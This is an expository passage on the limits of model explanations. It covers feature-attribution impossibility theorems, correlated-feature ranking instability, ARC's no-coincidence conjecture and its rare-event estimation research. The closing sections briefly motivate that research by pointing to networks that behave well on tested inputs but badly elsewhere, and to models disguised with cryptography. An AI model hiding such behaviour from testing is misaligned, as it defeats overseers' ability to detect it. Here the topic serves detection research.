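An explanation can be much shorter if it only has to be right for a small region of inputs. If we fix 15 of the 20 input bits, only 32 inputs remain, and a table of 32 bits describes the function on them exactly, however complicated it is elsewhere. But there are 32,768 ways to set the fixed bits, and the tables for all of them together contain the original 1,048,576 bits.

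Smoothness also helps when inputs are continuous. Suppose a credit score changes by at most 2 points for each $1,000 of income. If an applicant's score is 640, the explanation "the score is about 640" is accurate to within 1 point for any income within $500 of theirs, provided nothing else changes. In general, if the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the output at one input is accurate to within δ for every input within a distance of δ/L.

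Rao claims that for larger regions the length of the explanation grows only with the logarithm of the radius. His proof divides the region into small cells, each with its own output value, but leaves out the space needed to store those values. With ten features and a radius ten times as large, there may be around 10¹⁰ cells. A simple function needs far less space, because a formula can produce all the values. Fewer cells are also needed if real inputs fill only a small part of the region. For example, an image may have a thousand pixels but vary in only about ten independent ways.

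### Different models with the same attribution

A feature attribution is a very short explanation, with one number per feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what people can infer from these numbers about how a model would respond to small changes in its input.

They consider methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores for an input always add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output on a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. This is a different sense of "complete" from the one used for methods that assert every true claim.
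- A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input.

For a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, these properties determine every score. A feature's score is its function's value at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. Changing the function near the input doesn't affect the score if these two values stay the same.

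Suppose several banks use models in which income (in thousands of dollars) contributes points, and the baseline is one applicant with no income. The table gives the points at four incomes, and the points change linearly between them. The applicant in question earns 50.

| Model | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Income's score at 50 | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | more points |
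| Fall | 0 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | fewer points |
| Flat | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | none |
| Offset | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 | more points |

An applicant who takes the score of 10 to mean that a higher income would help is right about Rise and wrong about Fall and Flat. Income scores 0 in Offset, although it matters as much there as in Rise. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that read scores this way, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit.

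They prove that this can happen at any input and for any pair of behaviours. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. To build it, we start with the desired behaviour near the input and bend the function further away until its average over the baseline gives the desired score. The proof requires that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of possible models includes functions with such bends. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second condition because they can represent any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces.

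Under these conditions, no rule based on the scores alone can do better than guessing in the worst case. Suppose a rule answers "rises" with probability p when income's score is 10. It is right with probability p about Rise and 1 − p about Fall. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is no better than a coin flip.

The theorem covers the worst model in a class, and typical models could be easier, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. In one example, the models are ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between 1/2 and 1, the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign from the model's slope there for more than a quarter of these models.

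They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, such as credit records, but no method did well on images. So the problem also occurs in ordinary trained networks.

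These are cases of underdetermination, like the OR and COPY programs in the first section. The scores can be exact, even when they are expensive to compute, and still fit models that behave differently. More information about the model removes the problem:

- If the model is linear and we know the baseline, a feature's score reveals its weight, unless the feature's value equals its baseline average.
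- For very small changes, the model's rate of change at the input gives the right answer.
- If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, we can run the model on enough nearby inputs.

For example, suppose the output can change by at most 0.05 per $1,000 of income, and we want to know whether raising income by up to $10,000 could change it by 0.05 or more. The output would need at least $1,000 to change that much and at least another $1,000 to return to its original value, so running the model at each $1,000 step up to $10,000 is enough to detect the change. The number of runs grows quickly if several features change together. For a similar question about ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect.

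The theorem covers the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features without regard to the values of the other features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version that uses those values, but they haven't proved it.

### Correlated features

Attributions are also unstable when several features carry the same information. Suppose a dataset records each person's height in both centimetres and inches. Two training runs with different random seeds may produce one model that uses only the centimetres and another that uses only the inches. The models make the same predictions, but a correct feature ranking puts centimetres first for one and inches first for the other.

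Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn this into a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. No ranking method can always reflect the model it describes, give the same ranking after retraining, and place every feature strictly above or below every other. They call the third requirement completeness, meaning only that the ranking has no ties. The proof needs only two models like those above, because reflecting both models requires opposite rankings, while stability under retraining requires the same ranking for both.

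How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often retraining produces such models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores from at least 25 retrained models, which gives a stable ranking with ties between interchangeable features.

Averaging across models makes the ranking describe the bank's training procedure. If the bank refuses someone with the model that relies on income, a ranking that ties income with debt may be wrong about that model. The problem here is that the data doesn't determine which model the bank gets. In the Rise and Fall example, the bank has one particular model, but the attribution doesn't reveal how it behaves.

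### Whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation

Some researchers hope that the behaviours we care about have good explanations, even though most functions don't. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, few mathematicians would believe this was chance.

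The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, makes this idea precise for circuits of logic gates in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper is about reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so the whole circuit does too. A circuit C that takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits has the property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

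The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a checker V that takes a circuit C and a text, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- If C has the property P, there is a text, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no text makes V accept.

The text serves as an explanation. The property would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle of its inputs, as random reversible circuits probably do. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. We would expect about 1,000 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns every input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

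The conjecture lets the checker accept some circuits that lack the property. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and shuffles the rest without any pattern. It has the property with probability about 37%. When it does, the only explanation anyone can give is that the first n bits are untouched, so the checker has to accept that. It will then also accept the other 63% of such circuits, which lack the property. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

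The conjecture still appears to be open. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if it is true, the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance. The center also acknowledges that the conjecture might be true for an uninteresting reason, such as the existence of a checker whose texts don't describe any structure. Jacob Hilton writes that the center would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny share of random circuits had the property, since having it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

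Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. The coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. This is surprising only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They show that this holds for very wide, deep networks exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU doesn't meet this condition, and a random ReLU network's outputs on different inputs become more alike with depth. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU corrects this.

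Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. They also point out that someone can use cryptography to disguise what a model does. This means we may not always find an explanation, but the conjecture only requires that one exists, and whoever disguised the model may know the explanation.

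An explanation may exist that nobody understands. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi have proposed a principle of explanatory optimism, roughly that people can understand the explanations of what neural networks do. They argue that research on the inner workings of networks can't succeed without it. The theorems about Kolmogorov complexity neither prove nor refute the principle, because they cover the length of explanations, not how well people understand them.

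### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center's plans don't depend on people understanding the explanations. Its *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it. The explanation doesn't have to be simpler than the system, so the counting argument doesn't apply.

The test is whether the algorithm can estimate a network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs. This matters most for rare events. Suppose a detector flags a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. We can estimate the three separate probabilities with about 3 million runs, but we would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see all three conditions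 hold at once.

By the matching sampling principle, every type of network has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, that meet three conditions:

- The estimator takes no longer than a certain number of random runs, up to a constant factor.
- Its average squared error is no larger than the error from those runs.
- It is mechanistic, which means that it reasons from the network's structure.

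Each input has two parts, and the estimator has to work on average over random choices of one part, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the inputs it has checked and outputs 100/2ⁿ for a network with n input bits, until an explanation supports an output of 1 on other inputs. This principle is meant to protect against networks that behave well on every input tested but badly on others. But the Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle as a whole.

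ARC has made progress on special cases. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes an estimator that needs less computation than sampling for feedforward networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs. Trained networks are harder because training can add structure that the estimator must be given. Winer hopes to detect this structure as training adds it. The method would also have to work for real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which no simple formula describes.
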